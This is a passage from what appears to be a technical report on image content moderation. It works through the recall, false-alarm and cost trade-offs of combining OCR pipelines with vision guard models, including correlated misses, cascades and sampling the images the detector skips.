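An operator can run an OCR pipeline and a vision guard together and flag an image when either one does. Suppose the first has a recall of 90% and the second 84%. If their misses are independent, the combination misses only the images that both miss:

combined recall = 1 − (1 − 0.90) × (1 − 0.84) = 1 − 0.10 × 0.16 = 98.4%

The false alarms add up as well. If each check has a false-positive rate of 1% and their false alarms are also independent, these are the results for the platform's million images:

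| Rule | Harmful images caught | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 900 | 9,990 |
| Second check alone | 840 | 9,990 |
| Flag if either check fires | 984 | 19,880 |
| Flag only if both fire | 756 | 100 |

Adding the second check catches 84 more harmful images but also flags 9,890 more harmless ones, or about 118 for each extra catch. An operator could automatically block images that both checks flag and send those flagged by only one to a reviewer. Reviewers would then receive 228 harmful images and 19,780 harmless ones a day, still more images than the first check alone would flag.

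The two checks are unlikely to fail independently, because an image that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Blur makes text harder for both to read, and if both shrink the image first, both lose the small print. Two guards may also have learned from the same public datasets, and neither will recognize a new slang term.

Suppose both checks always miss the same 50 of the 1,000 harmful images, and their misses on the other 950 are independent. The checks still have recalls of 90% and 84%, but together they miss about 56 images, instead of the 16 they would miss if all misses were independent, so their combined recall is 94.4%. In the worst case, the second check catches nothing that the first one missed, and recall stays at 90%.

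Two vision guards, ResponseGuard and GuardReasoner-VL, both did worse on images than on text. Na's results suggest this may be because their developers left the vision encoders unchanged during safety training. GuardReasoner-VL gave only about 6% of its attention to the image when it reached a verdict, compared with 47% if its attention had been spread evenly. Na offers this explanation as a hypothesis, since no test compared unchanged encoders with retrained ones, and adding a trainable visual path to ResponseGuard did not improve its overall results.

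An OCR pipeline and a vision guard differ more, so their misses probably overlap less. About half of the invitations in Yu's videos appeared only as gestures or codes, without any telling words on screen. Yu reports almost zero recall for the text pipeline on these. That figure can't describe detection in general, because the pipeline's average recall was 69.2%, but it makes sense if it measures whether the pipeline could locate the invitation within the video. The highest-recall version of the combined system found 60.1% of the gesture and code invitations.

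That system gave the OCR transcript and the video to one model, rather than running separate checks and flagging a video when either fired. Its average recall was 67.0%, slightly lower than the text pipeline's, and its average F1 was 45.6%, against 54.9% for the text pipeline. Flagging a video when either check fires can't give a lower recall than the better check alone, but a single model with both inputs can miss something that the text pipeline would have caught.

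The two checks also raise some false alarms on the same images; a screenshot of abuse, for example, may trigger both. Because of this overlap, the "either" rule adds fewer false alarms than the table predicts, and the "both" rule removes fewer. An operator can measure the overlap by running both checks on the same labelled images and counting the ones that both get wrong.

### Sending only some images to the costly check

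A cascade saves money by running a cheap check on every image and a costly one on a selection. The average time per image is:

average time = time of cheap check + share passed on × time of costly check

If a text detector takes 12 milliseconds per image and sends the 20% of images that contain words to a vision guard that takes 1,136 milliseconds, the average is 12 + 0.2 × 1,136 = 239 milliseconds per image. The platform then needs about three graphics cards, instead of the thirteen it would need to run the guard on every image.

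KidsNanny uses this design. Its first stage takes 11.7 milliseconds per image, and an image skips the text model if it looks clearly safe and the OCR module finds no text in it. The developers don't report how many images with text the module misses. Their results also don't show that skipping the text model saves time, because the average of 120 milliseconds on the full test set was practically the same as on the 44 images where the text decided the verdict.

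The detector only has to find text, not read it, but any image whose text it misses never reaches the vision guard. It is most likely to miss handwriting, faint print, decorative lettering and words on clothing, some of which the guard might have read. The share of harmful images in which the detector finds text therefore limits the cascade's recall, just as the share whose text is read correctly limits recall in an OCR pipeline. Images that are harmful without any words need a separate route to the guard.

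A cascade can also pass on the cases in which the first check is unsure. *Towards Selection of Large Multimodal Models* proposes sending low-confidence OCR results to a multimodal model. Na tried a version of this with ResponseGuard. Passing on the least confident half of all cases cut its error rate on the rest from 17.2% to 5.5%, and on images from 20.1% to 8.4%. The guard was therefore still wrong about roughly one in twelve of the images it kept, which a second check would never have received. Passing on half the cases would also be slow, averaging about 5.2 seconds per image with the small GuardReasoner-VL as the second check.

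To estimate how much harmful text a text detector misses, an operator can send a random sample of the skipped images to the costly guard, but this is slow because harmful images are rare. Suppose the platform skips 800,000 images a day, and 50 of them contain harmful text that the detector missed. A 1% sample would contain 8,000 images a day and, on average, one harmful image every two days. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the guard would also flag about 160 harmless images in those two days. Sampling more heavily from images that the detector almost sent to the guard would find its misses sooner.
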